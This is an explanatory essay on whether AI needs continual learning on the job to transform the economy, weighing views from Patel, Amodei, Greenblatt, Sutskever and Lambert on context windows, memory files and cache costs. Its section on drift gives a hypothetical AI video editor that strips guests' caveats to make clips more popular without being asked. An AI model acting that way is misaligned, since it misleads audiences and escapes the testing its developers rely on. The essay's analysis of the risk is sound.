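# Is continual learning a necessary step toward transformative AI, and how urgent does that make drift after deployment?

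## What are continual learning, transformative AI and drift, and what would "necessary" mean?

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use, without losing earlier abilities. People do it in most jobs. Today's leading AI models mostly don't, or not in the way people do, because their developers train and release them, then leave the models themselves unchanged until the next version. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether AI could transform the economy without continual learning, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use the same words differently.

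### Training, use and the context window

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the model some text, compares the model's output with the output it should have produced, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this on an enormous body of writing, then on narrower material, such as answers that people have rated or problems whose solutions a computer can check. After the company releases the model, the weights normally stay fixed.

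The model can be written as y = f(w, x), where x is the input, w the weights and y the output. Training changes w, but ordinary use changes only x, so what a released model learns from its user affects its next answer only if it is included in x.

Suppose a firm with a weekly interview show uses an AI model as its video editor. The example comes from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who employs human editors and who argued that AI cannot replace them because it cannot learn on the job. On its first day, the AI editor has training that covered jump cuts and editing software, but not this host's dislike of zooms or this audience's habit of leaving during long introductions. A human editor would learn these things over some months. Patel's test was whether, after six months, an AI would understand the show and its audience as well as a human would. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able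 to learn that well in any white-collar job by 2032.

The editor does learn within a working session. If the host asks on Monday morning for less small talk, the editor cuts it for the rest of Monday because the request is in its context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Context windows have become large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about 2 million tokens (pieces of words), or some 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. But Tuesday's session starts with an empty window, so the editor leaves the small talk in again.

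The usual remedy is text memory. On Monday evening the editor writes a line about small talk into a file, and on Tuesday its scaffolding (the program around the model that gives it tools and memory) adds the file to the new input. The lesson is stored as text, and the model must read and interpret it each time with unchanged weights.

The firm could instead change the weights, to some extent. Google, for example, lets business customers adjust its Gemini models by low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable layers on top of a frozen model. The main obstacle to going much further is catastrophic forgetting. A network spreads its knowledge over all its weights, so the adjustments that fit it to one show also disturb whatever else those weights encoded. An editor trained only on this host's programmes might lose its command of Spanish subtitles. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024)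 write in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that networks tend to forget the old quickly and drastically when they learn something new, while the human brain naturally learns step by step. The article in Transformer attributes this difference to a division of labour in the brain between the hippocampus, which stores new memories fast in groups of neurons that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly. Developers can limit the forgetting by mixing old training material in with the new. That works for batches of material that people have prepared, but it is still far from an editor that learns from a mistake by the next day.

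### What counts as continual learning

Van de Ven and colleagues define continual learning as learning step by step from a stream of data whose make-up shifts over time. That definition suits research on bare neural networks, which naturally store what they learn in their weights. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps with tools and files, needs a broader definition because more of its parts can change.

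On the broader definition, an agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Whether an agent meets this definition is nearly a yes-or-no question, but how effectively it learns is a matter of degree. That depends on whether it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and skill efficiently from those updates, and keeps the abilities it already had. An update fails to persist if the system reverts to its earlier state, as when a session ends and the context window empties. This differs from forgetting, in which a new ability overwrites an old one. An update doesn't have to last forever to count as persistent. A context window that stayed open and usable through a project of several months would persist long enough to matter for that project.

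Such updates can land in five places.

| Place | What changes | The video editor some months in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | Training on past cuts and the host's reactions has made the house style a habit |
| Context window | The text now in view | The record of all earlier sessions is still open |
| Memory banks | Stored material that the agent looks up | A file of the host's preferences, with examples |
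| Scaffold | The program that calls the model | A new step checks every cut against the preferences before export |
| Tools | The software the agent can operate | A script, which the agent wrote in its second month, finds and removes silences |

Memory banks usually hold plain language, but they can also hold numbers taken from the model's internal activity, which a person cannot read directly. The agent does not have to make the update itself. The host could write the preference file by hand, which would still be an update but a poor sort of learning, since it takes the human attention that the firm hoped to save.

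Much of the dispute is about whether the last four places count. According to Transformer, they do not, because a model learns only when its weights change. In this view, a model with a database of notes resembles the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin. By that standard, the leading models with fixed weights do not learn continually. If the last four places do count, coding agents that keep instruction files for themselves are already continual learners, though weak ones.

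The same forecast can therefore sound like opposite answers, depending on how continual learning is defined. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described in-context learning as a weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning on the job. He thought that this and the broad knowledge from training might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He used "continual learning" to mean something further, which Anthropic was also working on but might not need. Someone who uses the broader definition could agree with the forecast and report it as the view that a weak form of continual learning might be enough.

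The disagreement is only partly about definitions. Patel suggested in the same interview that AI had advanced so fast in coding because the codebase serves as an external memory, which other kinds of work lack. Amodei answered that the context window was enough in this case, because a model that reads the codebase into its context immediately has what a new employee might take six months to absorb. Whether a video editor's knowledge could also be preserved in writing is an empirical question.

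Changing a model's weights counts as continual learning only if the changes persist. In November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. A notes file that grows from week to week meets the condition of persistence better.

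### Two thresholds for transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term is one of several older names for advanced systems, along with "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence". The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* warns that the choice of term can affect policy and how well laws work. In the argument over continual learning, the more specific problem is that people have two different thresholds in mind.

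One threshold is the replacement of whole jobs, such as most jobs that people do at a computer. The AI editor crosses it for one job when the firm no longer wants a human editor, which takes more than doing many of the editor's tasks. Patel thought in 2025 that if AI progress stopped then, many tasks would be automated but less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. For the same reason, revenue is a poor measure of this threshold. Amodei's claim that existing methods could bring in trillions of dollars might come true even if AI only automated tasks and people kept their jobs.

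The other threshold is the automation of AI research. It is far narrower, and it counts as transformative because it would probably speed up the development of better AI and lead to that AI taking over the other jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has named both thresholds and given rough tests for them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call a system a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human team in the world with no AI. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, all of them thought the automated researcher would more likely than not arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave the broader system a 35% to 65% chance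 of arriving before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of the researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complained that people who compare such dates are often predicting different events.

Patel's change of mind shows how far apart the thresholds can be. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel came to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". These positions are compatible, because an AI might cross the research threshold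 without being able to learn a job as people do, and then help to invent that ability.

### Four readings of "necessary"

Anyone who calls continual learning necessary for transformative AI still has to specify which updates count as continual learning and what threshold AI must cross to count as transformative. "Necessary" can also mean at least four things, and three of them appear in the replies to Patel's 2025 essay.

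On the strict reading of "necessary", AI cannot cross the threshold without continual learning. Patel came close to this view in 2025, for jobs though not for research, when he wrote that models unable to build up context could not work as actual employees of a firm. This reading is the boldest and the easiest to test, because a single AI that held such a job for a year without continual learning would refute it.

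A weaker claim is that AI could become transformative without continual learning, but later or at greater expense. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel, expected developers to find other ways to make up for low sample efficiency (how much a learner improves from each example or attempt). They could build many practice environments, use a lot of computing power where feedback is scarce, and train on far more data than any person sees, because a model only has to learn something once before the company deploys it many times. For the video editor, this would mean training in advance on the editing histories of thousands of shows, so that it has less to learn about the new host's tastes. Under this weaker claim, the case for continual learning depends on cost, and the price of computing changes from year to year.

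Or continual learning might be necessary for only some jobs. Greenblatt thought it plausible that learning was the limiting factor in Patel's podcasting tasks, but believed that something else held models back in most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, Greenblatt saw the models of mid-2025 as clumsy agents that were often confused. Models have improved a good deal at software engineering since then, but testing the claim still means checking each job and estimating how much of the economy consists of jobs that need continual learning. Patel's remark about codebases also implies that the need varies, and that it is greatest where working knowledge isn't written down.

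The last reading is that continual learning will arrive on the way to transformative AI, whether or not it is needed. This is a forecast, not a claim of necessity, but people often confuse the two. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, also replying to Patel in 2025, gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, against Patel's 2032. He reasoned that AI would first become superhuman at coding and then accelerate research, so that an invention that feels seven years off would come within months. The group's scenario *AI 2027* describes a clumsy version first, in which the developer retrains the model every week, and later every day, partly on data from real work. In February 2026 Amodei, who doubted that continual learning was needed for most purposes, also saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

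One person can hold several of these readings. They might think that learning in the weights is needed for video editing, not needed for AI research, and likely to exist by 2029 anyway. For planning, the arrival reading matters nearly as much as the strict one, because under both, AI systems end up changing after release.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a system's values or behaviour after release that its developer did not intend, whether or not the weights changed. Suppose the AI editor finds over several months that clips do better when guests sound more certain than they were, and starts cutting their qualifications without being asked. The editor has drifted, whether the habit came from weight updates that rewarded popular clips or from a line in its notes file saying that caveats lose viewers. Learning that the host dislikes zooms is not drift, because the developer hoped the editor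 would learn such things. A model that behaves badly the first time it meets an unusual request has not drifted either if it would have done the same on its first day, because the fault was already there and testing missed it.

Developers do much of their safety testing before release, so the more a system changes afterwards, the less those test results apply to it. If transformative AI requires weight updates during use, or will have them anyway, someone has to learn to control drift in the weights by the time such AI arrives. If notes and long contexts are enough, more of the change will happen in text that people can read and correct.

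## Why would an AI that cannot learn on the job fall short of transforming the economy?

The best-known case against relying on notes and long contexts comes from Patel (2025), who tried to use AI to help produce a podcast. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, he described spending more than a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models to tidy automatic transcripts, find clips worth posting on social media, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which ought to suit a language model better than almost any other work. Patel rated the models five out of ten. He found that impressive, but the models never got better with practice, however often he rewrote their instructions, and he kept paying a person to do the transcripts.

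His general argument has four premises:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A model with fixed weights begins every session with the abilities it had on release.
3. Written instructions and summaries cannot carry most of what a worker learns from practice into the next session.
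4. Developers cannot fill the gap by training the model further, because they would need a separate training programme for each small part of each job.

If all four are true, AI will do many of the tasks in most jobs without being able to hold those jobs. Patel reasoned this way when he estimated that less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped in mid-2025. He was answering Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two Anthropic researchers who expected white-collar work to be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because companies can easily collect data on each task. Progress did not stop, so nobody can check either forecast.

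Patel's dated forecasts are easier to check. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people to chase missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as humans do. He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, but seven years seemed a long time to him because the first GPT model had only just appeared seven years earlier.

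### What makes a worker valuable

Patel thought his human editors became good by noticing many small things about him and the audience and by thinking about their own methods. His second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), adds the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. But the training would have to allow for how that laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory's next small task would need another training programme. Patel thought this would cost more than it saved, whereas a person can pick up each task from a few words of explanation.

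In a long reply to the June essay, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Patel was generalising from an unusual job. He placed Patel in the top 1% of performers and argued that most hours of white-collar work are much less individual. That seems right, but it may help the case for automation less than it appears to. The best knowledge workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, as Patel wrote in December, so automating the ordinary hours would yield less than you would expect from how many there are.

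Mowshowitz also pointed out that training people is expensive. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and a residency of about four more, and in many other jobs a new employee spends years costing the firm more than they bring in. Nobody had spent anything comparable on teaching a model one job, and few firms had reason to, because better models arrived so often. The share of a worker's value that comes from learning on the job must vary a great deal between jobs, and neither writer had measured it.

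### What gets lost between sessions

Patel granted that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a whole paragraph himself and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph could be good. The model lost this grasp of his style when the session ended.

Patel illustrated why written instructions don't solve the problem by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and fails too, so the teacher improves them for the one after. No pupil ever learns, because playing takes practice. Patel saw something similar when he programmed with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which compresses a long session into a summary to free space in its context window. After the compression, the agent would often undo an optimisation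 they had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

The optimisation is weak evidence that text cannot carry skill, because the reason for the optimisation was a fact that fits in a sentence, and the summary happened to omit it. Mowshowitz, who had run into the same problem, suggested putting the reason in a code comment, where the agent would see it before changing anything, but did not yet know whether this worked.

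The essay sessions come closer to tacit skill, which a person cannot fully put into words. But everything the model learned about Patel's style came from text: the outline, the rejected suggestions and the paragraph he rewrote. With fixed weights, the model would return to much the same state if given the same text the next day. Even if Patel couldn't describe his style, he could have saved the examples and supplied them again. Mowshowitz proposed doing this, and called the whole difficulty a "skill issue", meaning that the user had not tried hard enough.

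Mowshowitz also responded to the saxophone example, arguing that someone teaching a model can give it tools and millions of words of notes, and can have it try again from the same state as many times as they like. With enough work, he expected to be able to write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The robot could then play the music without anyone learning the instrument, which might be enough for an employer who wants the same thing every time, but not for one who doesn't.

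Neither of them ran the obvious trial, in which the same model does a job for some months with and without a well-kept file of examples. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel rated the models at perhaps seven out of ten for finding clips. Both this score and his earlier one are rough impressions, and the earlier one covered other tasks too. Any real improvement presumably came from newer models and not from anything Patel had taught the old ones, so his complaint stood, although the firm would still have a better clip-finder than it had eight months earlier.

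### Greenblatt's reply: a difference of degree

If text cannot convey a skill, the firm might train the model further. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Patel thought this was a poor substitute for human learning, because his editors would never have become good if someone had had to build a practice environment for each part of their work. A smarter model might turn his comments into practice problems for itself, but he thought this would be very hard and might not suit every kind of task.

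Ryan Greenblatt replied that people probably learn on the job in much the same way. They see for themselves or hear from a colleague that something went well or badly, and they adjust. Models can do this too, but less well. They are poor at checking their own work, especially once training rewards them for passing their own checks, and they need many examples to learn. Greenblatt thought both weaknesses were differences of degree and that AI was improving on them. For the podcast tasks, Greenblatt expected simple further training with a little reinforcement learning to be enough already. Greenblatt guessed that companies did not offer this as an easy-to-use feature because they had easier gains to make elsewhere and because learning was usually not the main limit on agents.

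A difference of degree can still be enormous. Patel's June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, put the sample efficiency of models during training at a millionth of a person's. A commenter asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, and the reply was that little was public and that progress should be inferred mainly from how much companies stood to gain by it. Greenblatt's point matters more for how progress happens than for how fast. If the gap closes gradually, so will the number of jobs AI can't do shrink gradually, and economic transformation need not depend on a single invention.

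Greenblatt also estimated roughly that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that companies would soon be training models with 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as the best human learners, and used about as much computing as a brain does for the same learning, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Transformative AI may require far less than fully human learning.

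### Sutskever's agreement

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was the most prominent researcher to side with Patel. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that the emphasis on continual learning was important and correct. He said that humans don't meet the usual definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He pictured the first superintelligence as a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows very little and would be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor.

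Sutskever's reason was that models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to something new. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who does well after 100 hours. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to explain how people learn those, so he concluded that people may have a better way of learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each manoeuvre, because she can tell how badly she is doing. This is close to the self-checking that Greenblatt found lacking in models.

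Sutskever expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. He thought existing methods would keep improving and earn a lot of money, but would stall before producing such a system. His record gives this view some weight. But his company exists to pursue a different technical approach, and he declined to say what he thought the missing principle was, so outsiders cannot assess that principle.

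In June, Patel had mostly complained that models do not keep what they learn, whereas Sutskever complained that they learn badly in the first place. An AI video editor whose weights were updated every night would still disappoint if it drew the wrong lessons from the day's work, while one that drew the right lessons from a few examples might manage with a notes file instead of weight updates.

### From missing skills to an unchanged economy

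Models that cannot hold whole jobs might still change the economy a great deal. Mowshowitz expected firms to reorganise their work around what models can do, rather than give up on them because they don't fit jobs designed for people. A production company with four editors might have an AI make ten rough cuts of each programme and keep one editor to choose among them. That editor would still rely on months of learning about the show, but the other three jobs would be gone.

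As evidence that this was not happening, Patel pointed out that large firms were not using models to transform their work. He did not believe that slow adoption explained it. In December, he borrowed a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, arguing that skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in the economy at once, so AI with their abilities would too. It would be easier to hire than a person, since it could read all of a firm's messages in minutes, and a firm with one good copy could add more without risking a bad hire.

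Amodei partly disagreed. He told Patel that developers could set up Claude Code easily, yet large companies adopted it many months later than start-ups because their legal and security staff had to approve it and managers had to justify the cost. He also agreed that AI had not yet reached the level of his "country of geniuses". Slow adoption and missing abilities probably both held firms back. We cannot tell from low use alone which ability was missing, and Patel did not think continual learning was the only one. He expected companies to make significant progress on it by 2030, then discover that automating all knowledge work also required something else.

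### The December dilemma

Patel's December essay adds an argument based on what AI companies spend money on. They were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel wrote that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. By AGI he meant something like AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He quoted Beren Millidge, who compared this training to the old expert systems, for which companies paid experts to turn their thinking into code. Millidge took the effort involved as a sign that models still lacked the core of learning.

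Training skills in beforehand can be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job. A developer can teach a model to use a browser once, and every copy then has the skill. Patel anticipated this argument and accepted it for common tools, but thought that people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. If he is right, the training is insufficient but still useful. Companies also have to sell this year's models, whatever next year's can do, and a company that is unsure when learning on the job will arrive has good reason to invest in both. The training also appears to have helped. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* (2025) attributes a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better training environments.

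Practice in many environments might even teach a model how to learn. Amodei gave roughly this answer when Patel put the dilemma to him in February 2026. The first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and did not generalise well. Its successor, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to do things it had never seen. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for instance, it could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks grew. By June 2026 Patel had moved closer to this view, and credited such training with producing agents competent enough to start learning from real work. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether models that have practised in more environments learn an unfamiliar job faster.

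The other half of the dilemma, that AGI cannot be imminent without human-like learning on the job, assumes what Patel wanted to prove. AGI could be imminent without it if long contexts turn out to be enough, or if AI can take over AI research first and then invent the missing ability. In December 2025 Patel found the research route very implausible, and compared it to the joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. The spending on environments at least suggests that models don't yet generalise as well as people, because companies would not need so many environments if they did.

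### Skills that no simulator can supply

Patel's essay of June 2026 considers what companies could train models on. Models had improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether, for example, an order went through. Patel argued that a skill must also be "grindable", meaning that models can practise it many times in parallel. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents attempt the same missing feature, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Developers can build imitation websites instead, though this still took a lot of labour in 2026.

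AI's computer use may be improving faster than Patel suggested. Amodei had told him a few months earlier that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from around 15% to between 65% and 70% in about fifteen months. Patel himself expected quick improvement once AI could build accurate imitations of websites by itself.

He saw no such solution for some other skills, such as starting a business, fighting a court case or running an election campaign. The results may come only after months or years, and they depend on what other people do. Nobody can replay the same year a thousand times with one decision changed to see which decision mattered. An AI would have to learn these skills from a few attempts with ambiguous results, and the world would have changed by the second attempt. That requires sample efficiency, which models lack in training.

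Companies are betting that they can avoid this problem because practice on other tasks will carry over. As Patel described the bet, an agent with enough practice in simulated settings could have advised Lyndon Johnson on winning the 1948 Senate race in Texas better than Johnson could have advised himself. Patel called this an open empirical question. He doubted it mainly because Amodei had said that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If skill does not carry over even from short tasks to long ones, Patel reasoned, it is unlikely to carry over from office exercises to building a company. He admitted that he might be reading too much into the remark, and he probably was, because Amodei was explaining how models handle long inputs, not how well they transfer skills between kinds of work.

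An agent with very general skills would still need to learn about the particular business it ran, but it might do this in its context window as it worked. Patel objected that everything it learned would go to waste unless it was added to the weights. By his estimate, AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and almost none of that experience improves the models. He compared such a model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more case studies but never an internship. This gives companies a strong reason to want learning in the weights. Whether an agent needs it to run one business depends on how much of its experience fits in a context window and a set of files.

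## Can long contexts, notes and scaffolding replace learning in the weights?

Dario Amodei and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, both think a model can benefit from experience without storing it in its weights. Amodei argues that models already learn well within a long context, while Lambert argues that AI doesn't need to learn the way people do.

### Two arguments for leaving the weights alone

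In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei placed model training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A network starts from random numbers, without the structure a brain comes with, so it needs trillions of words to get to where a person begins. He placed in-context learning between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and thought that a million tokens could amount to days or weeks of human learning. If he is right, the poor sample efficiency of training matters less than it seems to, because the developer pays for that training once and a firm then only has to show the model the job.

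Amodei applied this to Patel's video editor. The AI would watch earlier interviews, go through the edit history, read viewers' comments online, question Patel and his staff, and work from what it learned. One remaining obstacle was that models could not yet use a computer reliably. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years Patel would be as happy with an AI editor as with a person who had been there for six months. The plan substitutes reading for experience, so it depends on how much of that experience somebody recorded, and an edit history often doesn't show why the host made a cut.

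Lambert had replied to Patel's essay in August 2025, in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He objected to the aim of making language models more like people. He compared AI development to aviation, where engineers had stopped trying to build a bird and were turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. Language models reason, he argued, though not as humans do, and he expected them to learn continually in their own way too. He thought more scale, context and memory would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". ChatGPT's memory feature had already become much better for him, and he expected stronger models to make it seem magical within 18 months, by about February 2027.

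The comparison with aeroplanes shows that a machine can do a job without copying nature's method. But Patel complained mainly that the models he used did not get better at their work, so Lambert's reply succeeds only if context and memory produce that improvement. Lambert also said that AI needn't be a drop-in replacement for a worker. That is a reason to care less about Patel's threshold of doing whole jobs, but it isn't evidence that AI will reach it.

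He made a narrower claim in early 2026, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *State of AI in 2026*. He said that a very capable model with a lot of context would appear to learn fast, and that many users had never tried providing that context. A writer could, for instance, give the model every blog post they had published and say which ones they liked.

### How a model uses earlier text

A model passes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the key describes what sort of information a token offers, the value contains that information, and the query describes what sort of information the token needs from others. To process a new token, the model compares its query with the key of every earlier token, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

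output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

In this formula, q is the new token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in a key. Researchers call this operation attention. If the host's request for less small talk is in the context, its tokens should get large shares when the AI editor reaches a stretch of small talk. Their values then influence the cut.

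Adding text at the end does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the program that runs the model stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token. This store is the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), and in a standard model it grows by the same amount with each token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives that amount as 2 × L × n × d × b bytes, where L is the number of layers, n the number of separate key-value pairs per layer, d again the number of entries in each key or value, and b the number of bytes per entry. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 comes to about 328,000 bytes. A context of 128,000 tokens needs 41.9 GB for a single user, more than half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies use.

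Amodei told Patel that longer contexts were an engineering problem, not a research problem. He was thinking of the need to store the whole cache and move it between chips.

### Six months of work in one window

Patel had asked how models would get to the 10 million or 100 million tokens that six months of learning might take. A rough calculation gives a number near the lower figure. If people talked to a new employee for all of six working months, about 1,000 hours, at 150 words a minute, the employee would hear 9 million words. That is 12 million tokens at 0.75 words per token, the conversion in Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, from the research group Epoch AI, starts from what a person reads and thinks in a day and arrives at about 35 million tokens a year, or about 17.5 million in six months.

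The memory needed for 12 million tokens varies greatly between models. The first three per-token figures below come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and the last comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 12 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 6.2 TB |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 327 KB | 3.9 TB |
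| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 840 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 10.7 GB |

With the September 2026 model, six months of talk would take up about an eighth of one H100's memory. DeepSeek achieved this mainly by having layers share one cache, compressing the entries for earlier text and storing each number in four bits. The model also has a small component that selects the cache entries that look relevant, and the rest have no effect on the next token. As a result, a context 256 times as long (a million tokens instead of 4,000) requires only a quarter more computation per token of output. However, the component may miss an entry that mattered.

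These figures weaken an objection in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, February 2026). The paper argues that engineers cannot remove the memory limit of such models, because the cache soon takes up more space than all the weights, and concludes that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights. For Llama 3 70B, with about 140 GB of weights, the cache overtakes the weights after about 430,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network. Even at half a byte each, they take up as much space as the cache for 310 million tokens, or nearly 13 years of talk at the rate above. The cache still grows linearly, but so slowly that storage no longer rules out keeping a working life in one context window.

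No leading company sells such a window, though. Morph's comparison, last checked on 28 November 2026, lists about 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That is 83 hours of speech, or two working weeks. Google had reached a million in February 2024, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). The leading companies' main models have stayed at 1 million, although Epoch AI had reported context lengths growing 30-fold a year and Lambert had expected 2 to 5 million tokens during 2026. Meta advertises 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, but Morph found no published test in which quality held up near that length.

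Price is part of the explanation. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but didn't release it because it cost too much to run. An agent also resends its whole context at every step, although companies give a large discount for cached text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. At those rates, 12 million tokens would cost $96 to read the first time and $2.40 at each later step. For an agent that took 500 steps a day, rereading the context would cost $1,200 a day, which is more than most firms pay a video editor. At the cached rate that DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash in June, it would cost about $17. Long contexts therefore become affordable on cheap models well before they do on the best ones.

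The calculation also leaves out everything the employee sees. Epoch AI assumed two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, which fills a million-token window in about half an hour. At that rate, 1,000 hours would take 1.8 billion tokens, and even DeepSeek's small cache would grow to 1.6 TB. A human editor doesn't remember every frame either, and an AI could keep the few that mattered and describe the rest, but it would have to decide what to keep before knowing what it would need.

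### Worse answers in longer contexts

Patel's other objection was that models get worse when their contexts become very long, and the evidence supports him. Morph reports that all 18 models the company Chroma tested got worse as the input grew. On RULER, a test of finding and tracking information in long inputs, Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.5 at 4,000 tokens and 66.6 at 128,000. Morph sells software for shortening contexts, so it has an interest in this finding, but the scores are public and users complain of the same problem.

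Amodei attributed this to companies sometimes training a model on short contexts and then serving it on long ones. If he is right, training can fix the fault, and the differences between models suggest that it can fix much of it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same generation as that Llama model, dropped only from 96.7 to 94.4 on RULER. Lambert recalled that OpenAI's long-context scores rose from around 30% to around 70% with the minor update to GPT-5.2. By March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed highly reliable at a million tokens, while the Gemini and GPT models of the time declined more noticeably.

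Training on long contexts is expensive. By Lambert's rule of thumb, doubling the training length roughly doubles the computing needed, after which developers can usually extend the context window by another factor of two to four. Long training texts are also scarce, since few documents run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Agents that work for days now produce records of that length, which should ease the shortage, although a long record of mediocre work may not be good training data. A company with enough money can relax these engineering limits.

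A model's history also includes its own mistakes, and it is less clear that engineering will fix this problem. Epoch AI describes models whose attempts to run a simulated vending-machine business went badly wrong, losing large sums long before their context windows were full. In ordinary chats, models can return to earlier errors so often that users prefer to start a new chat. People usually get better at avoiding a mistake after making it, but a model with a mistake in its context has to work out whether to treat it as a warning or as an example to imitate. Steven Byrnes goes further in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, arguing that no context window would be large enough because of limits on what fixed weights can represent.

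### Summaries, instruction files and retrieval

An agent that stays in a job for six months can't fit most of its past into a context window that holds two working weeks. The simplest way to handle this is compaction, the summarising that made Patel's coding agent lose the reason for an optimisation. Lambert described Claude Code turning 100,000 tokens of work into a bulleted list, a moment that heavy users dread. But Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its output by using its own notes. That is more text than its window holds, so the model must have dropped or condensed material along the way without losing focus.

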